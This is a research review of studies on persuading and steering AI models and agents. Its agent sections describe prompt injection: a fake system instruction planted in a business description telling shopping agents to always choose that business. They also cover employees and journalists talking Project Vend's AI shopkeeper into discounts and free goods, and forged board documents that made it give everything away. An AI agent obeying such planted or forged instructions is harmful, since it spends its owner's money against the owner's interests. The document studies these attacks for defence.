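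Philosophical questions can't show whether steering keeps a model accurate, since most have no agreed answer. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* stated that persona vectors, unlike the purpose-built vector, preserve accuracy when the user is right. Kelkar and colleagues dropped that comparison from the revised paper because the original scoring relied on keywords and had marked some correct answers as evasive. After an AI reviewer regraded the replies, Qwen was correct on all 16 factual claims, whether it was steered with the skeptic, judge or purpose-built vector or not steered at all. The user was right on only eight of those claims, and eight correct replies out of eight are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 31%.

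A developer also can't reliably tell from a persona's name whether to add or subtract its vector to reduce sycophancy. Adding the vectors for a scientist and a contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but on Qwen the researchers had to subtract them to get the same result.

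## Rank and sales tactics aimed at AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to search, buy, send messages or direct other agents, often taking many steps without anyone checking each one. Persuasion can therefore change what an agent buys, whom it pays and which orders it follows, as well as what it writes. The persuader may be another agent or a seller whose product page the agent reads, and its interests may conflict with those of the agent's owner.

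### Orders from a superior

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill found that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. They had two copies of the same model play one of 14 ranked pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. One agent then made a request from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that models should refuse. Some of these requests are mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. Burton (2026) covered the finding in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, published by Science News in August.

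The control swapped the ranks, so the teacher made the request and the principal answered it. The table shows how often the answering agent complied.

| Model | Lower-ranking requester | Higher-ranking requester | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
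| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 |

All six models complied more often with a superior. The differences were much smaller than the 16-point average in the main Wharton study, but compliance also started much lower here. Rank multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.3 to 1.7, compared with about 1.9 for the Wharton persuasion prompts.

Swapping the ranks also changes the role of the model that answers, and a model playing a teacher might be more compliant than one playing a principal, whoever is asking. No requester had equal rank, so the results don't show whether high rank raises compliance or low rank reduces it. Human annotators agreed with the model judge in about 80% of the conversations they checked, and a small imbalance in the judge's errors could produce a two-point difference.

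Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank has less effect on larger models, but their figures for Llama 3.1 70B are inconsistent. The difference is 2.1 points in the main results and 1.1 in their comparison of model sizes. For the 8B version it is 2.0 in both.

They also tried a system prompt that defined harmful compliance and instructed models to avoid it. GPT-5's compliance rate fell to 0.2% for lower-ranking requesters and 0.3% for higher-ranking ones, while Llama 3.1 8B still complied in 5.3% and 6.8% of conversations. The prompt made GPT-5 less willing to comply with anyone, not just with higher-ranking requesters. A similar instruction about authority bias cut the share of ordinary arguments that persuaded GPT-5 from 15.7% and 18.2% to 1.6% and 1.8%. Like the prompts against sycophancy, this instruction may have made the model reject good arguments too.

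These agents only talked to each other and had no tools, so the study doesn't show that they would carry out a harmful order. A model playing a subordinate may simply be portraying someone who obeys. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models respond to explicit instructions about authority without the deeper social reasoning behind human hierarchies.

### Persuasion and planted instructions in a simulated market

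Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an offer. Each customer wants a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. To measure the influence of manipulation, the researchers changed a business's description and counted the payments it received, out of a possible three.

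Three of the descriptions used persuasion, in the form of false awards and certificates, invented customer numbers and reviews, or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Two others used prompt injection, which plants commands in the material an agent reads and disguises them as instructions from someone entitled to give them. The simpler version contained a fake system instruction to always choose this business. The stronger one contained a false emergency notice, accusations of fraud and contamination against competitors, and an instruction not to contact them. The simpler version gives a clearer comparison with persuasion because the stronger one combined orders with false reasons.

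The five descriptions barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and injection often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Persuasion also increased payments to it, and false claims of authority and popularity worked particularly well on the two small models.

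The two kinds of attack need different defences. An agent never needs to obey a command in a restaurant's description, so a developer can train it to ignore all such commands. Claims about awards or customer numbers are sometimes true and useful, so the agent has to check them or decide how far to trust the source.

Speed also gave businesses a large advantage. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the model least likely to accept the first offer, chose it 60% of the time and the third offer only 13.3% of the time in the contractor market. A business might therefore gain more from answering quickly than from writing a persuasive description.

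### One line on a product page

Shopping experiments can isolate the effect of a single sales claim. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models compare two product pages on a simulated shopping site and put one product in the basket. In over 80,000 trials, the researchers added a line to one page, the other, or neither. The lines included "This product is a best seller!", a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, and a warning that the offer would end within an hour.

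For a selection of models, the table shows how many percentage points the added line moved the choice in the intended direction. The first column gives results for products with their original ratings and prices, and the second for pairs with identical ratings and prices.

| Chooser | Original ratings and prices | Identical ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
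| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

For most models, the added line affected the choice much more when ratings and prices gave no reason to prefer either product. GPT-4.1 Nano seems immune because it nearly always chose the product it saw first, which left the line little chance to change its choice.

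Cherep and colleagues describe agents as more easily influenced than people, but with the original ratings and prices, only eight of the 17 models moved further than the human average. That human average came from just 30 participants. The averages also include real benefits, such as free shipping and a free second item, so they don't measure persuasion alone. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, followed by the free second item and the best-seller line.

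Choice rates become less informative once an agent picks the promoted product almost every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If a claim adds a to the log-odds of choosing the product, and each extra percentage point of price subtracts b, the break-even price premium is

g = a / b

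With a = 2 and b = 0.2, the claim offsets a 10% higher price. If a model is less sensitive to price, b is smaller, so the same claim offsets a larger price increase.

The tests used pairs of headphones with matching specifications and ratings. On GPT-4o, a recommendation from audio experts offset a 19.8% higher price. A claim to be the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. "Only a few left in stock" offset just 1.6%, although GPT-4o chose the scarce product 95% of the time when prices were equal. A neutral sentence that wasn't meant to persuade offset 2.0%, so the scarcity claim had no advantage over it.

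For Claude Sonnet, by contrast, the expert recommendation offset a price difference of only 1.6%. At equal prices, the scarcity claim made Sonnet avoid the product, which it chose just 19% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues attribute the recommendation's small effect to Sonnet's strong response to price. But GPT-4o was about as unwilling to pay 10% more for an identical product, so unwillingness to pay that premium doesn't explain the difference between the models. Sonnet may respond more strongly to smaller price differences, or the recommendation may influence it less.

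Expert recommendations also had to come from the relevant field to have much effect. On GPT-4o, a recommendation from audio experts offset only 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine, while one from experts in the right field offset 21.6%. These figures are approximate because each category had only six pairs of products and some results moved by up to about eight points when the researchers reworded the task.

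Models reacted similarly to endorsements when they had more products to choose from. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a page with eight products, varying their positions, prices, ratings and labels at random. The agents were more likely to choose a product labelled "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose one labelled "Sponsored". All three models preferred the top row but favoured different columns, and telling them to ignore position didn't reduce these preferences much.

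### How a small shift adds up

Allouah and colleagues also had an AI seller rewrite product descriptions using sales data about competitors. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping.

Suppose that two sellers offer identical headphones, one at $130 and the other at $135. Without a sales claim, agents choose the dearer pair 30% of the time. A new description raises this to 32.5%, a gain at the bottom of that range. Assume also that agents make a million separate purchases, that the effect is the same each time, and that the rival doesn't respond. Then

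extra sales = 1,000,000 × 0.025 = 25,000

extra revenue = 25,000 × $135 = $3,375,000

buyers' extra cost = 25,000 × $5 = $125,000

The buyers lose far less than the seller takes in, because they still get headphones and would have paid $130 for the other pair. Most of the seller's extra revenue would otherwise have gone to the rival.

An owner would have trouble noticing the shift. Over 100 purchases, the description would add an average of 2.5 choices of the more expensive pair, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 4.6. Over a million purchases, the description would add an average of 25,000, while chance typically moves the total by only about 460.

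The assumption that the effect is the same each time is more plausible for agents than for people, because many customers may use the same model. It can still fail when the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that an update switched Gemini 2.5 Flash from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. The rival could also rewrite its own description and win back some or all of the sales.

### Project Vend

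In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop, with real goods and money, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack.

Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if almost all the customers were staff, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It did refuse requests for sensitive goods and dangerous instructions, so training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to refuse unprofitable ones.

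The shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost. Employees' enthusiasm had encouraged the agent to stock the cubes, but it set the prices without doing any research, so persuasion wasn't the only cause. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the loss came from discounts and gifts.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes other changes, including better research tools, a record of what each item had cost, and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

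The chief executive may have contributed little to the improvement. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes.

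The newer agents were still easy to mislead. During a vote on the chief executive agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper agent accepted the claim, then mistook the vote for an election to the job itself and announced that a member of staff had won. The people running the project had to step in.

The Wall Street Journal tried both versions in its newsroom in late 2025, as Joanna Stern described in an article republished by To Vima. A journalist told the first version to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. The second version held out until a colleague produced forged board documents suspending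 the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. A spending limit like this doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock.

Project Vend had no control group, such as a similar shop whose customers didn't try to manipulate it or a human shopkeeper who faced the same tricks. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions between phases, while employees grew tired of asking for discounts. The project documents failures involving real money, but it can't show how often other agents would fail or which change improved the results.

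### When the owner wants the agent to defer

Many owners want their agents to respect rank. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a manager agent reviews the work of other agents and can send it back. A worker agent that ignored the manager's instructions would be useless, even if it never followed a harmful order.

Vijjini and colleagues tested only requests that the agents should have refused. If a request is legitimate, an agent's owner might want it to comply more often with a superior. A fuller experiment would include both kinds of request from superiors, equals and subordinates. A well-designed agent would give extra weight to a superior's legitimate instructions but refuse harmful ones whoever gives them.

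Reviews and endorsements can likewise be good evidence. If two products have the same price and rating, choosing the one a trusted reviewer recommends may get the owner a better product at no extra cost. Paying 20% more for it is sensible only if the owner values the recommendation that much. The experiments with a generic shopping request can't show whether the higher price is justified, because the owner in them has stated no preferences.

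Cherep and colleagues therefore added a sentence about the owner and tested six models. Telling the agents that the owner distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the sales lines. Telling them that the owner values such recommendations highly made them follow the lines almost every time, with little regard for price or rating. Owners can easily control this kind of influence, but not precisely, since someone who values expert advice usually cares about price too. Neither sentence protects an owner from a false endorsement, because the agent would still have to check whether Wirecutter had recommended the product.

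## Prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering compared

A sentence in the prompt may not be precise enough for an owner who wants a shopping agent to give expert advice some weight but not too much. Someone who hosts an open-weight model can also fine-tune it or add a vector to its activations, and several studies have compared these methods with prompts on the same goals. Prompts worked better for emotions and for roles that need knowledge. For personality, activation steering now works about as well as prompts, and in one large comparison it beat a standard prompt on most models. The prompts in all these comparisons are instructions or descriptions, such as telling the model to pretend that it is angry, and none of them tries flattery, authority or any other persuasion technique on the model.

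### Eight emotions and six tests

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built PsySET, a benchmark for steering emotion and personality that also measures side effects. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger, guilt and pride, then gave it six tests adapted from research on people. In two of the tests, the model reports how it feels, first using a list of labels and then in its own words. In another it recalls an invented memory, and in a fourth it completes an ambiguous situation, such as a text message arriving late at night from an unknown number. The open-ended score is the share of free-text answers in which a judge model detects the intended emotion.

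In the last two tests, the model completes word fragments such as "he_l", which could become "heal" or "hell", and picks ten words from a long list. A published lexicon rates English words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance, so the researchers could calculate how far the chosen words were from the intended emotion.

The table shows the main results for each method. "Strong" prompts asked for an intense emotion, and the examples were five short statements such as "You feel like yelling."

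| Method | Intended emotion in open-ended answers | Intended label chosen from a list | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instruction | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Strong instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector in all layers, moderate | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, strong | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
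| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Only the strong vector applied to all layers beat the prompt with examples on open-ended answers, but it ruined the prose. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat a fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method, because they don't count broken text as emotional expression. At the moderate setting, the same kind of vector changed the tone of the answers but almost never changed the label the model chose. One steered answer said that a language model has no feelings, then described how furious it would be if it had any.

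Five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of answers, and they also ranked the prompt with examples first and the two-layer vector second, though by smaller margins. The results for three other models were similar. Prompts with examples reached 89.5% on Llama 3.1 70B, 93.9% on Gemma 3 4B and 93.0% on Qwen3 4B. A vector in two middle layers beat the prompt only on Llama, with 91.5%, and its fluency was 2.5 compared with 3.8 for the prompt.

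The prompt's lead on the single-word tests means less because its five example statements, which describe clenched jaws and yelling, give the model angry vocabulary to reuse. The plain instruction, which has no such vocabulary, did no better than the vector. On Llama 3.1 70B, the examples gave no advantage on these tests.

The comparison also didn't give every method the same information. The texts used to build the two-layer vector began with an instruction to pretend to feel the emotion. When the researchers removed that sentence, the open-ended score fell from 73.2% to 45.5%, and the share of correct labels fell from 98.6% to 5.7%. Much of the best vector's effect therefore came from a prompt. The researchers removed such instructions from the fine-tuning texts so that the model would learn the style and not the command. Fine-tuning's lower scores may be due to those texts as much as to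 the method. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that few studies compare activation steering with fine-tuning.

PsySET measured personality with a questionnaire, situational questions and essays. Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two when the goal was extraversion. A steering vector in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situational questions and the essays. The essay result is weak evidence, because the program that scored the essays identified a human writer's traits correctly only 61% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. Prompting was still the strongest method across the five traits.

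### Setting the strength with words or a number

A prompt can ask for a little anger or a lot, but these words don't specify an exact intensity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested five levels of intensity in three differently worded prompts, all with the same kind of examples. The table gives the open-ended scores for Llama 3.1 8B, using anger to represent all the emotions.

| Prompt | Very low | Low | No qualifier | High | Very high |
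|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pretend that you are a human experiencing … anger" | 76.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| "Simulate the language and tone of someone feeling … anger" | 24.4% | 66.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| "Act as if you are … feeling anger" | 70.7% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

When prompts asked for very little emotion, 77% of answers showed a recognisable emotion with the first wording and 24% with the second. Above the middle level, stronger words hardly changed the score, partly because the measure counts irritated and furious answers alike. But when the researchers themselves compared answers at different strengths, vectors also gave more reliable control than prompts.

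A steering vector's strength is set by a number, and the emotion grows as the number rises. In one test, the model had to say what Carlos felt when he noticed Dana whispering. With a sadness vector at strength 2, it said he felt uneasy and curious, and at 3.5 it said he felt sad and lonely. At 5, the model began to make grammatical mistakes, writing that the whispering "made him feel like I'm all alone".

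The best steering strength depends on the model. It was around 5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma 3 4B. Anyone who moves to a new model has to search again for both the best layers and the best strength.

Users of closed models can steer them only through prompts, and some models respond to prompts much more than others. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given principle. They covered 32 principles and 500 questions. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions, GPT-4.1 moved moderately, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when told to reject something. The effect also varied by principle. Answers about conformity barely changed, while support for hedonism rose on request but hardly fell. Developers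 therefore can't expect "slightly" and "strongly" to have the same effect across models or principles. In the same study, activation-based methods also offered only limited control.

### A wider search for the right injection

In April 2026, Leonardo Blas and colleagues challenged the finding that prompts are better for steering personality. They argued that earlier studies had often tried too few steering strengths, in units that made the best ones hard to find. Blas and the last author, Emilio Ferrara, had also worked on PsySET.

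Suppose that the average activations for sociable and reserved statements are 8,000 units apart in one layer and only 10 apart in another. A researcher who tries strengths from 1 to 8 with a vector of length 1 can move an activation across most of the gap in the second layer. In the first layer, a strength of 8 moves it only 0.2% of the 4,000 units from the midpoint to the sociable average. The researcher would conclude that the first layer doesn't work, although the strengths were too small to test it properly.

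In the units that Blas and colleagues use, a strength of 1 reaches from the midpoint to the average, so it equals 4,000 of the old units in the first layer and 5 in the second. They search as follows:

1. Add the vector in one layer at strength 1 and have the model answer a set of situational questions.
2. Score the answers for the trait with a small classifier, which costs almost nothing to run, and for fluency with another.
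3. Raise the strength by 1 and repeat, with no upper limit.
4. Stop when average fluency falls below 95% of its normal level, when more than 5% of the answers are clearly worse than normal, or when the answers stop changing.
5. Do the same in every layer, for each of the Big Five traits and in both directions, and keep the best setting for each.

The best strength can be well beyond anything in the original statements. For openness on Gemma 3 12B, the best strength was 8, which is eight times as far from the midpoint as the average open-minded statement.

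GPT-5.1 then scored the answers from the best settings, and from a standard method called personality prompting, which describes a person with the trait in a short paragraph. The published score is

Φ = 6 + (average score when steering up − average score when steering down)

with each average on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that didn't respond at all would score 6, and a perfect one 10. Subtracting 6 gives the gap between the two directions in points, which is easier to read.

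| Model | Gap with personality prompting | Gap with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Injection scored higher on 11 of 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4% of the published score. These percentages understate the gains because the published score includes 6 points that a model gets for doing nothing. On OLMo 3.1 32B, the 16.4% gain means that the gap almost doubled. Personality prompting did better on two of the Gemma models, and almost no injection worked on the smallest, Gemma 3 1B.

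The calibrated vectors also gave good control over the strength of a trait. Between no steering and the best setting, a straight-line relationship with steering strength accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the trait score in 89% of cases, so a developer who wants half the effect can start with roughly half the strength. The host can also change the vector in the middle of an answer. Blas and colleagues switched on a vector for sadism partway through a model's essay about *Finding Nemo*, and Nemo's anxious father began to enjoy his captives' fear. When they switched to another vector, the story returned to a rescue.

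### What the challenge leaves open

Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their units and their wider search, but they also built some of their vectors differently. PsySET built its personality vectors from texts in which the model answers yes or no to statements about itself. Blas and colleagues tried this method and also built vectors from the model's activations as it made the statements itself. They searched for the best setting of both kinds in the new units. On the situational questions, the vectors built from whole statements gave the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons, and no other kind did so in more than 2.1%. Better vectors may therefore explain as much of the result as better units do. Running PsySET's original vectors through the new search, against the same prompts, would help to separate the two effects.

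A stronger prompt was also available. Personality prompting corresponds to PsySET's descriptive prompt, which turns examples into a smooth paragraph. In PsySET, a list of separate examples moved extraversion further. The search chose a layer and a strength for each trait and direction on each model, but nobody tuned the wording of the prompt. The search and the final comparison apparently used the same kind of situational questions, perhaps even the same ones, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many settings, as with the best of 11 emotional sentences. A fair comparison would tune both methods on one set of questions and test them on another.

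Fluency here means that a classifier trained on grammatical judgements accepts the sentences, so an answer can count as fluent while ignoring the question. The answers were also short, at most 64 tokens, and began with "I would". None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters or used reasoning, and the measured comparison covers only the Big Five. It doesn't show whether a vector would keep a personality consistent through a long conversation, or whether the model could still do other tasks well.

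The result also doesn't show that the models would act differently, since they only wrote what they would do. In the risk-taking experiments, vectors built from descriptions of a person changed the models' questionnaire answers but not how they gambled. The vectors here come from first-person statements, so they might have the same weakness. The result does show that an untuned vector is a poor measure of what activation steering can achieve.

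### Vectors that learn from prompts

Prompts and vectors both change a model's activations, so researchers can compare the changes directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, take a reply that a model wrote under a steering prompt and run the model over the same reply twice, once with the prompt and once without. For each token of the reply, they subtract:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the steering prompt) − hᵢ(without it)

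The change a prompt makes, Δ, was large for some tokens and close to zero for others. When a prompt told Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, for instance, the change came in bursts. An ordinary steering vector instead acts equally strongly on every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with the trait, which may be one reason it damages the text.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

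h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned in training. If w·h + b is 2 for one token and −1 for the next, the method adds 2αz to the first token's activation and leaves the second unchanged. Training makes the steered activations resemble those the prompt produced, using only replies in which the prompt worked and the text remained coherent.

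They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) and adjusted each vector until it produced text as coherent as the prompt did. The table gives the average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
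| Strength set token by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set token by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the strength token by token helped a lot in a single layer but made little difference when the method steered every layer. Most of the improvement came from learning from the prompt and from training all the layers together. This also suggests why PsySET's injections into all layers went wrong. Its vectors were derived from each layer separately, so nothing prevented their effects from accumulating.

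Prompts easily beat the ordinary vector in the first row but narrowly lose to the method in the fifth, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which steering method it uses. The better vectors also need a working prompt to learn from, so they are partly a way of storing that prompt's effect. They can beat the prompt because their training leaves out the cases where it failed.

On AxBench, a collection of 500 concepts per model, the same method scored 0.87 out of 2 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.73 for prompts and 0.79 for the best fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 1.12, 1.08 and 0.63, respectively. However, the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

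*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares the timing of prompts and activation steering. A prompt comes at the beginning but can still guide the answer much later, because later tokens attend to it. The paper examines whether activation steering could use the same mechanism and so do less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Prompting and activation steering can work better together than alone. When Blas and colleagues combined personality prompts with their best injections, the combination beat both methods on 13 of 14 models, by 5.6 to 21.9% over the prompt and 3.3 to 26.7% over the injection. On Gemma 3 27B, where the injection alone had done badly, the gap between the two directions was 1.5 points with the injection, 3.0 with the prompt and 3.5 with both.

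Heyman and Vandeputte found the same for instructions about format, such as writing in a particular language or dividing a reply into sections. Models followed 62 to 86% of these instructions when the prompt contained them. Adding a vector to one layer, with its strength set for each token, raised the rate to between 83 and 93%. Mistral 7B gained most, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Gemma 2 9B went from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

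Neither study explains why the combination works. The prompt may specify what to write, while the vector makes the model less likely to drift from it. Alternatively, both methods may strengthen the same effect, in which case a stronger prompt might work as well as adding the vector. Comparing the combination with a prompt alone, tuned with equal effort, would help distinguish between these explanations.

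### Goals that suit a vector, and goals that don't

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompts scored around 3.0 overall whether the goal was broad or detailed. Activation steering could match or beat prompts on the broadest goals but did worse as the goals became more specific. The best activation steering method averaged about 2.4 for both personality and sentiment, and 2.3 for features of language.

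*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, adding an ordinary steering vector in layer 15. The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly the answers expressed each kind of behaviour.

| Goal | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Types of character, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
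| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Their explanation is that a vector can change the manner of an answer but can't supply facts. A model needs to know about radium to imitate Marie Curie convincingly, and naming her in a prompt leads it to use that knowledge. This is plausible, and public figures also came last in the paper's separate test of different strengths. The rest of the order is less certain, because the types of character peaked higher than the personality traits in that test.

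The vector also made the answers much worse. Relevance to the question averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompts, and coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. A personality score of 90.8 is of little use if the model no longer answers the question. Blas and colleagues searched every layer and stopped when fluency fell, so they might have found a less damaging setting, but their fluency check wouldn't have detected a loss of relevance.

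Bas and Novak also found that a larger distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict better steering, with a correlation of −0.05 over the 50 behaviours. The distance may still be a convenient unit for a search, but a developer can't use it to predict which goals will work.

A Norwegian study shows what can happen without a search. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six open-weight models a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and compared the answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. They measured the distance as

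d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the model's five scores, μ holds the human averages and Σ describes how people's scores vary together. With only one score, d² would be the squared number of standard deviations from the average, so a model two standard deviations away would get 4.

Three of the six models failed an attention check and were excluded from the comparison. For the other three, a prompt describing an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent cut the distance by 44, 62 and 77%. The prompt contained no scores, but it described the person's moral outlook as moderate and typical of Norwegians.

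Andersen and Dichas built each activation steering vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences. The vectors flattened the profiles instead of moving one value at a time. Steering Gemma 4 towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. On Qwen3 14B, two vectors raised the distance from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4. Prompts describing the same moral outlooks moved the scores in the intended direction on all three models.

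This is evidence only against a quick injection, not activation steering in general. The researchers used layer 15 in every model and chose the strength using only one, which was among those that failed the attention check. A smaller distance can also be misleading. Pushing Gemma 4 towards betrayal cut its distance from 5.4 to 1.9, even though its loyalty score rose instead of falling. The vector had flattened the answers, and a flat profile happened to be close to the human average.

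### Who can use which method

On a deployed model, the best-performing method may not be available. The operator in this table is whoever runs the service.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Control of strength | Persistence | Visibility to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | An ordinary account | A few extra tokens | Words only, with uneven effects | As long as the message stays in the context window | Readable in the conversation log |
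| System prompt | A developer's account, or control of the service | Extra tokens in every conversation | Words only, with uneven effects | Every conversation, until someone edits it | Readable as text |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a seller's fine-tuning service | Training examples, computation and new tests | The amount of training, which is hard to adjust afterwards | Every conversation that uses the new weights | No trace in the conversation; the operator must know which weights are running |
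| Activation steering | Write access to the running model | Example texts and a search for each model, then little per answer | A number, sometimes with a nearly proportional effect | Only while the host applies it | No trace in the conversation; the host must log the setting |

Users of a closed model can steer it only through the input, while hosts of open-weight models can use every method in the table. The company behind a closed model can also use them all, but its customers would have no direct way to tell whether it was adding a steering vector.

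Prompts are also the easiest method to undo. An operator can delete a sentence in seconds, but a later message or a planted instruction may override it just as quickly. Text can't switch off a steering vector, though it can still change how the model responds. A host who wants a mild, steady change in tone has good reason to try a vector, but a prompt is the better place to start when the goal depends on facts or detailed instructions.

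### Persuasion has not had the same test

No published experiment appears to have compared a persuasion technique with activation steering on the same model and the same requests. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) compares prompting with activation steering in simulated negotiations, where the model persuades rather than being persuaded. The two methods changed the agents' manner in somewhat different ways, but the rate of agreement and the prices didn't differ significantly.

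None of the studies in this comparison tested persuasion against a plain instruction. The Wharton and door-in-the-face experiments compared it with neutral wording or a bare request, not with a system prompt telling the model to answer such questions directly. Such an instruction might work better than any appeal to a sister or a famous scientist. The success of PsySET's prompts therefore can't be credited to persuasion, and the gains in the persuasion studies can't be ranked against those from steering vectors.

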